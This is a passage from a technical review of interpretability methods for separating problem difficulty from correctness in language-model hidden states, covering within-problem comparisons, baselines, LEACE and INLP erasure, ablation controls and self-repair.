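Comparing two attempts at the same problem is the strictest available control. The problem's wording, topic and difficulty are the same for both attempts, so the researcher doesn't have to label difficulty or decide whose difficulty to measure. The comparison also controls for nonlinear traces of difficulty, which LEACE can leave behind, because any function of the problem's difficulty has the same value for both attempts.

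The comparison also removes any other information that stays the same across attempts at a problem. For example, a probe might detect that a model lacks the method a problem requires and therefore fails most attempts. That is useful information about the model's competence, but the probe scores 0.5 because the information is the same in every attempt. The comparison also can't assess probes at the end of the prompt, since their output is the same for every attempt. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports within-question results for only three detectors of false answers, because the other methods it tests give one score per question and would always get 50%.

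In the same paper, the gap between pooled and within-question scores depends on the question set. On TruthfulQA, one of the three detectors scored noticeably lower within questions than it did on the pooled data. On TyDiQA-GP, the two scores were much closer for all three detectors.

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a positive result. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, and the one he studied, with 2.6 billion parameters, does so four times. Kirin recorded its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. His probe ranked 74% of same-question pairs correctly, with a 95% interval from 64% to 83%. Difficulty can't explain this result because both answers in each pair are to the same question.

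However, a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens got 75% of the same pairs right. The information was therefore visible in the text, and a probe on hidden states had no clear advantage. Kirin also found that the model usually stated the wrong answer sooner than the right one. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the rest. The probe may mostly detect that the model is about to answer too quickly, which resembles the short failures in two of Bulut's problems.

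Kirin's two attempts to repeat the result elsewhere were inconclusive. The probe was right in 57% of pairs on a sister model and 53% on GSM8K, and both intervals include 50%. The GSM8K test also shows that this control leaves fewer usable problems as models improve. About 95% of the model's GSM8K answers were correct, so of 2,000 problems with four attempts each, only 93 had both a right and a wrong answer that Kirin could compare.

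*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) controls for difficulty when training the probe. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. Before fitting a direction, it subtracts each problem's average activation, as Bulut did in his later check. This removes every constant difference between problems from the recorded data. A monitor can't do this with only one attempt at a new problem, because it has no average to subtract.

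### Adding a question-only baseline

With one attempt per problem, a researcher can instead train a predictor on facts about the question and measure how much the internal signals improve its predictions. Bulut did this in a test he had designed in advance. His baseline used the problem's human difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which of two small models was answering. He then added 15 summaries of the model's first 512 tokens, such as its uncertainty about the next token and how much its hidden state changed from one token to the next.

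Adding the internal signals raised the AUROC for predicting success from 0.828 to 0.853. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.026 runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the signals may add nothing or quite a lot. Adding them lowered the AUROC for predicting a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch with 4,096 tokens, from 0.875 to 0.785, but the interval for this change also includes zero.

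The main test had only 33 attempts, so its estimates were noisy. For example, leaving the human difficulty level out of the baseline raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.914, a change three times the size of the estimated gain. Bulut describes the main result as a failure to detect a gain, not as proof that there is none. His within-problem results give much tighter limits.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In Kirin's data on 1,164 logic questions, adding the hidden states to a baseline that used only the model's confidence in its tokens raised its AUROC by 0.153. When Kirin added six facts about the question to the baseline, including the depth of the proof and which option was correct, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.530 to 0.681 and the gain from the hidden states shrank to 0.053. The gain may have shrunk partly because he also changed how he combined the features.

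The interval for the smaller gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether it includes zero depends on how the software arbitrarily breaks ties when it divides questions into groups for cross-validation. Kirin tried 31 random orders, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

A weak baseline makes a probe look more informative about the attempt than it is, because any difficulty the baseline misses is counted as information about the attempt. Bulut acknowledges that a probe on the activations before the first token would be a stronger baseline than his counts from the text. Simple baselines can still leave little for a probe to add. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses three categories of question with average success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. Hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-only baseline, from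 a set that included one based on the category, and this difference is within the noise.

### Matching problems by difficulty

A third option is to compare only problems of similar difficulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) groups MATH test problems by the dataset's five difficulty levels for each of three models. In all 15 groups, a probe on internal signals had a higher AUROC than a language-model judge, by 0.021 to 0.188. From this, the paper concludes only that the probe's advantage isn't confined to easy problems.

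Problems at the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty for a particular model. Suppose it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and another in 50%. With ten attempts at each, a score that only ranks the easier problem above the harder one predicts which attempts are correct with an AUROC of 0.74. A probe could therefore beat the judge at every level by detecting finer differences in difficulty, without any information about the attempt. *Auditing the Judge* cautions that its levels are annotations and not measurements.

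Using the same problems for two models has a similar limit. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* gave each reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart the same problems, so the choice of problems can't explain a difference between the two. But the difficulty values come from a population of models, so a problem with a given value is still easier for the more capable model of the pair.

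*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares two versions of each problem, one clean and one with an inserted error, and counts a failure only if the model gets the clean version right. This excludes problems the model couldn't have solved. But the paper then compares signals from failed and recovered runs, which can come from different problems. Errors in hard problems may be harder to recover from, so difficulty could still affect that comparison. An inserted error may also leave a different trace in the activations than a mistake the model makes on its own.

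### Regressing difficulty out of a score

A researcher can control for difficulty with regression, by predicting the probe's output from the difficulty label and subtracting the prediction. This requires neither repeated attempts nor matched problems. LEACE does something similar to an activation, but regression changes only the probe's output, after the model has finished running.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a small transformer as a probe to predict correctness from the hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.814 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger one. They then regressed out difficulty, the problem's source, the length of the solution, the length of the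 answer and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell to 0.729 and 0.722, so a little under three quarters of the probe's advantage over chance remained.

Subhnil and colleagues removed all five variables together, so their result doesn't show that difficulty accounts for the missing quarter. Solution length differs between attempts at the same problem, so regressing it out can also remove information about the attempt. If wrong answers tend to be hasty, as in some of Bulut's and Kirin's data, haste is part of what a correctness probe should detect.

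The regression can also remove too little. Subhnil and colleagues took their difficulty values from the datasets, so any part of the model's own difficulty that these values don't predict can stay in the score. Even if the values were perfect, a linear regression would remove only the linear part of the relationship. The remaining 0.72 or 0.73 may therefore still depend a good deal on difficulty. The researchers sampled at least four solutions per problem, so comparing solutions to the same problem in their data could show how much.

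They also compared the probe with a classifier based on 11 features of the written solution, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. The classifier scored 0.778 and 0.773. The probe beat it by less than 0.04, and they had decided in advance to require a lead of at least 0.05 before concluding that the probe uses information in the hidden states. As in Kirin's study, much of what the probe detects is also visible in the text.

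### Whether the model uses difficulty

These controls show what a probe measures, but they can't show whether the model uses difficulty. A correctness probe could have the same pooled and within-problem AUROC whether the model relies on its difficulty signal or ignores it.

The controls also don't change the model's behavior. If a model stops early on problems that look hard, a within-problem comparison won't change that. Kirin did try to use his probes to improve the model's answers. He steered the model with directions chosen in seven ways, but none consistently changed its success rate. He also used a probe to decide which questions should get more passes through the layers. This worked no better than choosing at random, though he tested it on only 50 questions. These experiments don't show what deleting difficulty would do either.

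Someone who wants only a cleaner monitor has an option between controlling the data and editing the model. They can copy the activations, erase difficulty from the copy and give that to the probe, while the model continues with the originals. This cannot harm the model's competence, but the erasure may remove some information about correctness that the monitor needs.

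## Did the ablation remove difficulty, and nothing else?

A change in accuracy after an ablation is hard to interpret until we know what the edit removed. If accuracy stays the same, the edit may have left difficulty in place, and if it falls, the edit may have broken something unrelated. This applies to Usama and Chang's deletion of correctness directions, which changed 5.5% of answers, and to Dawes and colleagues' deletion of a problem's hierarchy, which made a chat model lose 39% of its correct answers.

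### Tasks where the model must need the property

Jiang tested ablation on tasks that leave little doubt about what the model needs. His main experiments use small models with four layers and 128-entry activations. Some are transformers, and the others (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU) carry a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. He trained them on three tasks:

- **Parity:** the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and at every position the model outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
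- **S₃:** each token stands for one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the model outputs which of the six possible arrangements results.
- **Dyck-2:** the input is a string of two kinds of brackets, and the model outputs how many are currently open, up to ten.

In each task, the probe predicts the correct output itself. For Parity and S₃, Jiang usually edited the last layer, so no later layer could recompute the answer. If an edit there doesn't reduce the model's performance, it can't have removed the answer.

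He measures the cost as a relative loss,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

For example, a model that falls from 100% to 60% on Parity, where chance is 50%, has lost 0.8.

Deleting only the probe's direction lowered accuracy by between 0 and 0.049 on Parity and S₃. But in 58 of the 60 models Jiang trained across the three tasks, a refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of its original value. The small loss therefore doesn't show that these models hardly need to represent the answer in order to give it, because most of them still represented it after the deletion. A large loss doesn't show that the edit removed the property either. On Dyck-2, deleting one direction removed close to a third of the accuracy, although a refitted probe could still recover the answer perfectly.

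Jiang then used INLP, with a limit of 100 directions, and the result reversed. On Parity and S₃, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension caused a loss of at most 0.039. On Dyck-2, INLP always reached the limit of 100 directions. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 already caused a loss of 0.31 to 0.64, so Jiang also compared the two edits at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.83 from INLP and 0.04 from the random edit.

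He repeated the test on two pretrained models with 768-entry activations, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. He fine-tuned each model four times per task and let INLP remove up to 256 directions. The table shows averages over the four runs.

| Task (chance accuracy) | Model | Directions deleted | Refitted probe's accuracy afterwards | Relative loss, INLP | Relative loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
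| Parity (0.50) | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity (0.50) | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck-2 (0.09) | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck-2 (0.09) | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of these 16 runs reached chance within the limit, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss that complete erasure would cause. The losses also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. The comparison for Pythia on Dyck-2 is weak, because deleting a third of the activation does a lot of damage whichever directions one chooses.

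Testing a single direction can be badly misleading. For Mamba-130M on Parity, at the layer where the probe was most accurate, deleting the probe's direction reduced task performance by 0.02%, while INLP, which removes multiple directions, reduced it by 89%.

These models must represent the answer to a problem in order to give it, so the near-zero losses from deleting one direction clearly understate the harm of removing the answer. This makes Jiang's case against the single-direction test convincing. It doesn't suggest that removing difficulty would be as harmful as removing the answer, because a model never has to output how hard a problem is.

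One run, in a small Mamba model trained on Parity, seems to show erasure without harm, but it is poor evidence that a model can do without the erased answer. INLP reached chance after removing 23 directions, and a refitted probe scored 0.514, yet the model's accuracy didn't fall. Jiang notes that this is the only case where complete linear erasure didn't reduce accuracy. But the edit was at the last of four layers, followed only by the output stage. Output stages are nearly linear, so this one shouldn't be able to recover an answer that no linear probe can read. Perhaps a final normalization made a nonlinear trace readable, or perhaps the refitted probe missed a signal. In both cases the answer was still in the activation after the edit.

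### Language survives its own removal

Refitted probes also recover the deleted property in much larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to improve the mathematics of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, by suppressing information about the problem's language. They recorded activations at the last prompt token for the same MATH problems in 11 languages, and built a ten-dimensional subspace from the differences between the languages' average activations. They then projected this subspace out of the activations for MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in the same languages.

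In three models, a probe trained before the edit identified the language in only 24% to 36% of cases afterward, where chance is 9%. In the fourth, R1-Distill-7B, its accuracy was still 94.6%. A probe trained on the edited activations was more than 99.7% accurate in every setting tested.

The average activations for eleven languages differ along at most ten directions, so deleting a ten-dimensional subspace that contains those differences makes the averages equal. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess, but only on the problems that supplied the averages. Punglia and colleagues built the subspace from MATH and tested it on MGSM, where the averages probably differ along slightly different directions. Even a small remaining difference is enough for a probe if the activations for each language are tightly clustered. A difficulty eraser fitted on competition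 problems could fail in the same way on grade-school problems.

They also edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved the MGSM problems. The basic version weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it near the output. They tried 37 configurations with different subspaces, strengths and formulas, and counted how many answers were correct and how many were in the problem's language.

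| Configuration | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Most answers that meet both criteria | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that raised accuracy most also switched almost a fifth of the answers into another language, so fewer answers did what the user wanted. Only one configuration improved the combored score. It gained 1.60 points, or 44 answers out of 2,750, and some of that gain may be luck because it was the best of 37 configurations.

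Punglia and colleagues then changed the prompt instead of the activations. They kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. With English examples, the accuracy of GLM-Z1-9B rose by 6.5 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 77 points. Changing the language of the examples can therefore raise accuracy by as much as the edits did, with a similar side effect. When the prompt kept the English examples but also asked GLM-Z1 to answer in the problem's language, 97% of its answers were in that language, and accuracy was still 3.9 points higher than with the normal prompt.

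A similar control would help with difficulty. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered a model towards "easy", its accuracy rose, but it also wrote shorter answers with more code. One could ask the unedited model for short solutions in code. If its accuracy rose as much, the steering result would be weak evidence about difficulty.

### When the refitted probe is too weak

A refitted probe can also fail because of how the researcher trains or tests it, which makes the erasure look more complete than it is. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used LEACE to erase one attribute at a time from image models' activations for photographs of faces, testing four models and 85 pairs of attributes. When a linear probe was trained and tested on the same images used to fit the eraser, its AUROC was always exactly 0.5, or chance level. LEACE guarantees this result mathematically, so it doesn't show whether the erasure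 works on new images. On new images, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The gap for linear probes comes from estimation error, which grows with the number of entries in an activation and shrinks with the number of examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that, when the attribute is strongly encoded, the squared error is roughly proportional to the number of entries divided by the number of examples. Its face experiments used tens of thousands of images for 768 entries. Difficulty datasets can have fewer problems than entries, so we should expect erasers fitted to them to leave much more of the attribute behind.

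A probe's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. Researchers usually penalize large probe weights to prevent overfitting, but if the penalty is too strong, the probe misses faint signals. In one of Jiang's settings, a stronger penalty lowered a probe's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418 on the same activations, with no erasure. The signal left after an ablation is often faint, so a penalty that works well on normal activations may be too strong for edited ones.

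### Nonlinear traces

Avitan and colleagues used LEACE to erase sycophancy, gender or the safety of a response from the middle-layer activations of 13 language models. A nonlinear probe (a small neural network) trained on the edited activations was still, on average, about 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label.

Their method, MANCE, removes such traces step by step:

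1. Train a small neural network to predict the property from the activations.
2. For each activation, compute the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the most similar unedited activations, and keep only the part of this direction along which they vary.
4. Reduce the activation's component along the remaining direction by a limited amount, then return to step 2. Retrain the network every eight rounds.

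Step 3 is the new idea. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural activations lie in a thin, curved region of activation space, and that an edit damages other information less if it stays inside this region.

To measure the damage, Avitan and colleagues trained probes for a second property that the edit should preserve, such as profession when they erased gender. The strongest version of MANCE begins with LEACE and another quick correction. It kept the loss on the second property to at most 3 points in 37 of 39 settings, and brought the nonlinear probe to within half a point of the guessing baseline in 32 of them. A version without step 3 kept the loss that low in 30 settings and brought the probe that close to the baseline in 11. They found a similar pattern in another 80 settings with image models.

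These results probably overstate somewhat how well MANCE removes information. MANCE produces a new set of activations in every round, and the researchers used the test data to pick the round with the least remaining information. LEACE produces only one result, so there was no such choice to make. The researchers also measured the remaining information with one type of neural network, and Jiang cites an earlier nonlinear eraser that blocked one kind of probe but not another.

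The gender results are the most relevant to difficulty, because gender correlates with profession in the paper's data much as difficulty correlates with what a solver needs. MANCE hid gender in only 3 of 13 models when it was allowed to lose 1 point on profession, and in 12 when it was allowed to lose 5. So better algorithms can remove nonlinear traces, but removing a property still loses some information about the properties it correlates with.

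Avitan and colleagues edited stored activations and didn't run the models afterwards, so their results show that a probe can still read profession, but not that a model would still solve problems. Running MANCE inside a model would also be slow, because it searches for similar activations separately for each activation in every round. They present the method for yes-or-no properties, so difficulty would first need a cut-off between easy and hard, and differences in difficulty within each group could remain.

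d_model, a group that trains language-model agents to do interpretability research, reports on the forum LessWrong that its agents designed erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally surgical edits. The post doesn't report any effect on task accuracy. In a comment, a reader describes removing the difference in averages between two structural classes from a protein model. A further edit to the shape of the classes still lowered the model's probability for the correct amino acid by 2%. The result is informal and comes from a different kind of model, but it fits the idea that networks can use information that LEACE leaves behind.

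### Difficulty among the correct answers

Linear erasure can also leave a linear trace of the erased label within groups. For a correctness probe, the important groups are correct and wrong attempts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this trace is often unavoidable. If two labels are associated, an edit can't hide one both overall and within each group defined by the other without also removing the linear signal for the other label.

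Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 80% of its attempts right on easy problems and 20% on hard ones. The activation has two coordinates, difficulty (−1 for easy, 1 for hard) and correctness (1 for correct, −1 for wrong). Their correlation is −0.6, so LEACE sets the difficulty coordinate to zero and adds 0.6 times its original value to the correctness coordinate.

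*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes task-conditional LEACE, a variant that removes only the difficulty signal that exists among correct attempts or among wrong attempts. In the example, it leaves the second coordinate unchanged and replaces the first with −0.6 times the correctness.

| Attempt | Second coordinate after LEACE | Second coordinate after task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, correct | 0.4 | 1 |
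| Hard problem, correct | 1.6 | 1 |
| Easy problem, wrong | −1.6 | −1 |
| Hard problem, wrong | −0.4 | −1 |

After LEACE, the average is 0 for both easy problems (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6) and hard ones, as the theorem requires. But if you look only at correct attempts, you can still tell easy problems from hard ones perfectly. After the task-conditional edit, all correct attempts look the same, and so do all wrong ones. Only the correctness signal remains, which is what the designer of a correctness monitor wants.

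The variant does not hide difficulty overall. Most correct attempts are on easy problems, so a probe that reads correctness can still predict difficulty. The variant would therefore be unsuitable for testing how a model performs without any difficulty signal. Fitting it also requires labels showing which attempts were correct, though applying it does not.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested the task-conditional variant only on image models. In chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, erasing information about the tube with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The task-conditional variant kept it at 0.865. After either edit, the tube was about equally readable among patients with the same diagnosis. On the face images, most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, and the variant's advantage over LEACE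 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Difficulty and correctness are strongly associated, so they should be more like the X-ray case.

### Damage that has nothing to do with difficulty

Deleting a random subspace can do so little damage that a larger drop in accuracy after an ablation is weak evidence that the erased property matters. In Jiang's small transformers, deleting about 96 of 128 random directions lowered accuracy on Parity by 0.001. A random deletion of this size shrinks the signal for the answer to about a quarter on average but rarely changes its sign, and a yes-or-no output depends only on the sign. Dyck-2 has 11 possible outputs, so the same shrinkage causes many errors. LEACE deletes a single dimension for a single label, so the matching random control deletes one direction out of several thousand, which will do almost nothing on any task.

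A fairer control deletes random directions with about as much variance as the probe's direction. Jiang did this for single directions, matching variance to within 20%. Deleting these random directions lowered performance by at most 0.004, so variance alone doesn't explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction. For whole subspaces, he matched only the number of dimensions.

Deleting a direction can even do harm when the model doesn't use the property at all. Researchers first noticed the underlying problem with patching, in which they replace part of one activation with the same part from another input. As Jiang notes, patching a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, while the effect runs through a pathway that is normally dormant. Projection can do something similar. Take an activation (a, D, 0), where a is the answer, D is difficulty, and the third coordinate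 is 0 on every normal input. Let the model's output be a plus twice the third coordinate, so it ignores D completely. Now suppose a probe for D points along (0, 1, 1). This probe reads D correctly, because the third coordinate is always 0. Projecting out its direction turns the activation into

(a, D/2, −D/2),

and the output becomes a − D. The edit has pushed difficulty into a coordinate that the model does read. The error is largest for problems far from average difficulty, so even a plot of accuracy by difficulty level would suggest that the model needs its difficulty signal.

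Fitting a probe well doesn't require giving weight to a coordinate that never varies. But Jiang warns that undoing a rescaling gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. Changing those coordinates moves activations outside the range the model usually handles. LEACE avoids this particular problem because it moves activations only along s, the direction in which they shift with difficulty, and s is zero in any coordinate that never varies.

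The choice of layer is another source of error. Jiang deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models and compared the damage with the probe's accuracy. For Mamba-130M on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), where the deletion lowered task performance by 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the deletion lowered it by 46%. In Pythia-160M, the probe was also most accurate at the last layer, and the most damaging edit was four layers earlier. Sanyal and colleagues edited the layer where their probe worked best, as did Usama and Chang, so both groups may have missed layers where the edit would have had a larger effect.

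### An experiment that could settle the question

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined linear erasure with a measurement of the model's behavior and called the method amnesic probing. Jiang credits it as the basis of his own test. A convincing experiment on difficulty would extend this method as follows.

1. **Prepare the problems.** Collect several thousand problems with human difficulty labels, and estimate the model's own success rate on each from repeated attempts. Use separate groups of problems to fit the eraser, train the probes and test the model. Run the experiment once for each kind of label.
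2. **Erase difficulty throughout the model.** Use concept scrubbing at every layer, on every token of the prompt and the solution. Also run a version that spares the first token, which limited the side effects in *Written Once, Read Differently*.
3. **Try to read difficulty again.** Let the edited model solve new problems, record its activations, and train new linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. Test them within each subject as well as across the whole set.
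4. **Check that the probes are strong enough.** Repeat the edit but remove only 90% of the difficulty component. Punglia and colleagues point out that one can undo a partial projection exactly, so difficulty must still be readable. A probe that can't find it here can't show that complete erasure worked.
5. **Measure accuracy at each difficulty level.** Count the answers that become right as well as those that become wrong, and record the length and format of the solutions.
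6. **Repeat everything with control edits.** Delete random subspaces of the same dimension, subspaces with the same variance, and a property that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the problem.

Step 5 needs many attempts per problem. With 100 problems in a difficulty level, an accuracy near 50%, and one attempt per problem before and after the edit, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is up to 7 percentage points. With ten attempts per problem, it falls to about 2 points.

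To help explain a loss of accuracy, researchers can also shuffle the difficulty labels among problems with the same topic and similar length, then erase the shuffled label as a control. The shuffled label is still related to topic and length but carries no other information about difficulty. If erasing it does as much harm as erasing the real label, the model was probably relying on topic and length.

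Another control restores information about difficulty after the edit. The researcher adds s · D to each activation, where D is the problem's true difficulty, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and s is the average shift in the activation per unit of D. If accuracy recovers, the edit lowered it by removing difficulty or something the model can work out from difficulty. If accuracy stays low, the edit probably destroyed other information.

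| New probes after the edit | Accuracy compared with the control edits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still read difficulty | No extra loss | Nothing about whether the model needs difficulty |
| Still read difficulty | Extra loss | The model depends on something in the deleted directions, which need not be difficulty |
| At chance, and strong enough in step 4 | No extra loss | The model can solve these problems without a readable difficulty signal |
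| At chance, and strong enough in step 4 | Extra loss | The model needs difficulty or information that correlates with it |

No published study appears to do all of this for difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues erased difficulty, but only from recordings. Usama and Chang edited running models, as did Dawes and colleagues, but both teams removed properties other than difficulty.

Even the full experiment couldn't show whether the model uses difficulty itself or a correlated quantity, such as the number of steps. Suppose the new probes were at chance, accuracy fell, and returning the label restored it. The model might still use the number of steps and recover enough of that information from the returned label. Shuffling can rule out only quantities that researchers have thought to measure, such as topic and length.

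## Does clean removal get harder in larger models?

Removing difficulty cleanly from a small language model would not show that the same can be done in a large one. Larger models usually have wider activations, more layers and more features, and each of these could change how much removing difficulty harms competence. There are plausible arguments that clean removal gets harder with size and that it gets easier. The relevant experiments remove or add properties other than difficulty, and few of them compare models that differ only in size.

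### Room for more copies

A wide activation can store the same information along many directions. If it does, a probe can still read the information after one direction is deleted, as Jiang found even in small models. INLP may then have to delete many directions.

Redundancy is less of a problem for LEACE. Suppose m coordinates each encode difficulty plus their own noise. LEACE subtracts the part correlated with difficulty from every coordinate, which removes only one dimension whether m is 2 or 2,000.

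However, LEACE is harder to fit in wider models, because its estimation error depends on the number of examples per activation entry, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* showed. With 5,000 labeled problems, there are 6.5 examples per entry at a width of 768 but only 0.6 at a width of 8,192. LEACE fitted on the same problems will therefore leave more difficulty behind in the wider model. Matching the precision of the narrower model's fit would require about 53,000 problems, and that many human-labeled competition mathematics problems would be hard to collect.

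### Overlapping directions

Another worry is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explores and *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) briefly explains. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, it can't give them all perpendicular directions, so some directions overlap. For example, three features in a plane can sit at 120 degrees to each other. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so projecting out one feature removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others.

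A network can tolerate such overlaps if the features are rarely active together. But every problem has some level of difficulty, so if difficulty overlapped with a feature the model needed, the two would interfere on every problem. Training may therefore push them apart. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that difficulty overlaps with other features as much as rare features do.

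Chance overlap between directions also shrinks as activations get wider. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so a random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared component of 1/d along any fixed direction. The typical cosine between two random directions is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.036 at 768 dimensions and 0.011 at 8,192. Deleting one of them removes on average 0.13% of the other's squared length at 768 dimensions and 0.012% at 8,192. Adding more random features doesn't change this average, but it increases the number of features that lose a little of their length.

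Training determines where a model's features lie, which weakens this argument for easier removal because it assumes they are placed at random. The damage from a given overlap also doesn't depend on width. The limit of 1 − r² on linear readouts doesn't either, because the correlations are the same when a wider model works on the same problems.

Larger models might have a small advantage here, because their probes tend to correlate slightly better with difficulty. The loss is at least r²/ρ², where ρ is that correlation. If rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, then with r = 0.6 this minimum falls from 54% for the weakest AMC probe to 46% for the best.

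### Recomputing difficulty in later layers

Larger models usually have more layers, so an early edit leaves more of them that could recompute difficulty. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of unlearning methods, similarly warns that even after an edit removes the whole bias subspace, the next layer may recover the information.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers run. Erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, although probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers. They conclude that part of speech has its causal effect mainly at layer 11. The same pattern would appear if later layers rebuilt part of speech after an early erasure, but too few layers remained to rebuild it after a late one.

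Concept scrubbing fits a new eraser at every layer because later layers can recompute an erased concept, and this takes more computing resources in a larger model. Belrose and colleagues needed up to 500 gigabytes to store the activations for all the fitting data. Recomputing the activations for each layer avoids this storage, but the number of layer computations then grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 80 layers needs about six times as many as one with 32, and each computation is larger. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, so these demands are a weak reason to call removal infeasible.

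### Self-repair

Other parts of a network sometimes seem to make up for a deletion, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it by ablating single attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token, which is the model's score for that token before it converts scores to probabilities. They compared this with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to the logit:

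self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The study found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mainly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average, and its size varied widely. Even for the same attention head, it could be almost zero on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another.

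Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from normalization. The network rescales the final activation before computing logits, so if removing a head shortens that activation, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

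Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a neuron cancels 70% of a head's contribution to the logit, deleting the head also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30% of that contribution. There may also be real backups, later heads that can perform the same function as an earlier head but don't while the earlier one is active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair needs no reaction to damage. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They varied the strength λ of this signal instead of deleting it. The strength ranged from 1 (normal) through 0 (halfway between the values for the true and the false statement) to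 −1 (the value for the opposite statement). At each strength, they measured how much downstream units contributed to the verdict.

For most units, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ.

A unit with a = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 in the normal model, where it works against the correct verdict, and +0.5 at λ = 0. The unit responds at the same rate over the whole range, though comparing only these two points could suggest that a backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

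This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but weaker support for a general theory of self-repair. The researchers studied one task at one answer position, and they selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, only seven of the ten downstream heads followed a line. The researchers also suggest that self-repair looks so noisy because setting a component to zero or to its average changes the signal by a different amount on every prompt. That explanation is plausible, but a true-or-false task isn't enough to establish it for ordinary text.

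*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers some independent support. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the suppression that other heads normally exert fell almost to zero. But cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce those heads' response to a full deletion, so the response seems to depend on more than that connection.

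None of these studies shows that self-repair grows with model size. Rushing and Nanda show that it exists at several sizes, while Ahmad and colleagues' main models are all about the same size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* covers several models, but the amount removed differs between them.

Self-repair also need not prevent clean removal. If other components keep the answers correct after difficulty is removed, the model has kept its competence, as intended. This compensation would mislead only someone who concluded from it that the original model never used its difficulty signal. The removal would fail if difficulty reappeared in later layers, which probes refitted there can detect.

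### Comparing models of different sizes

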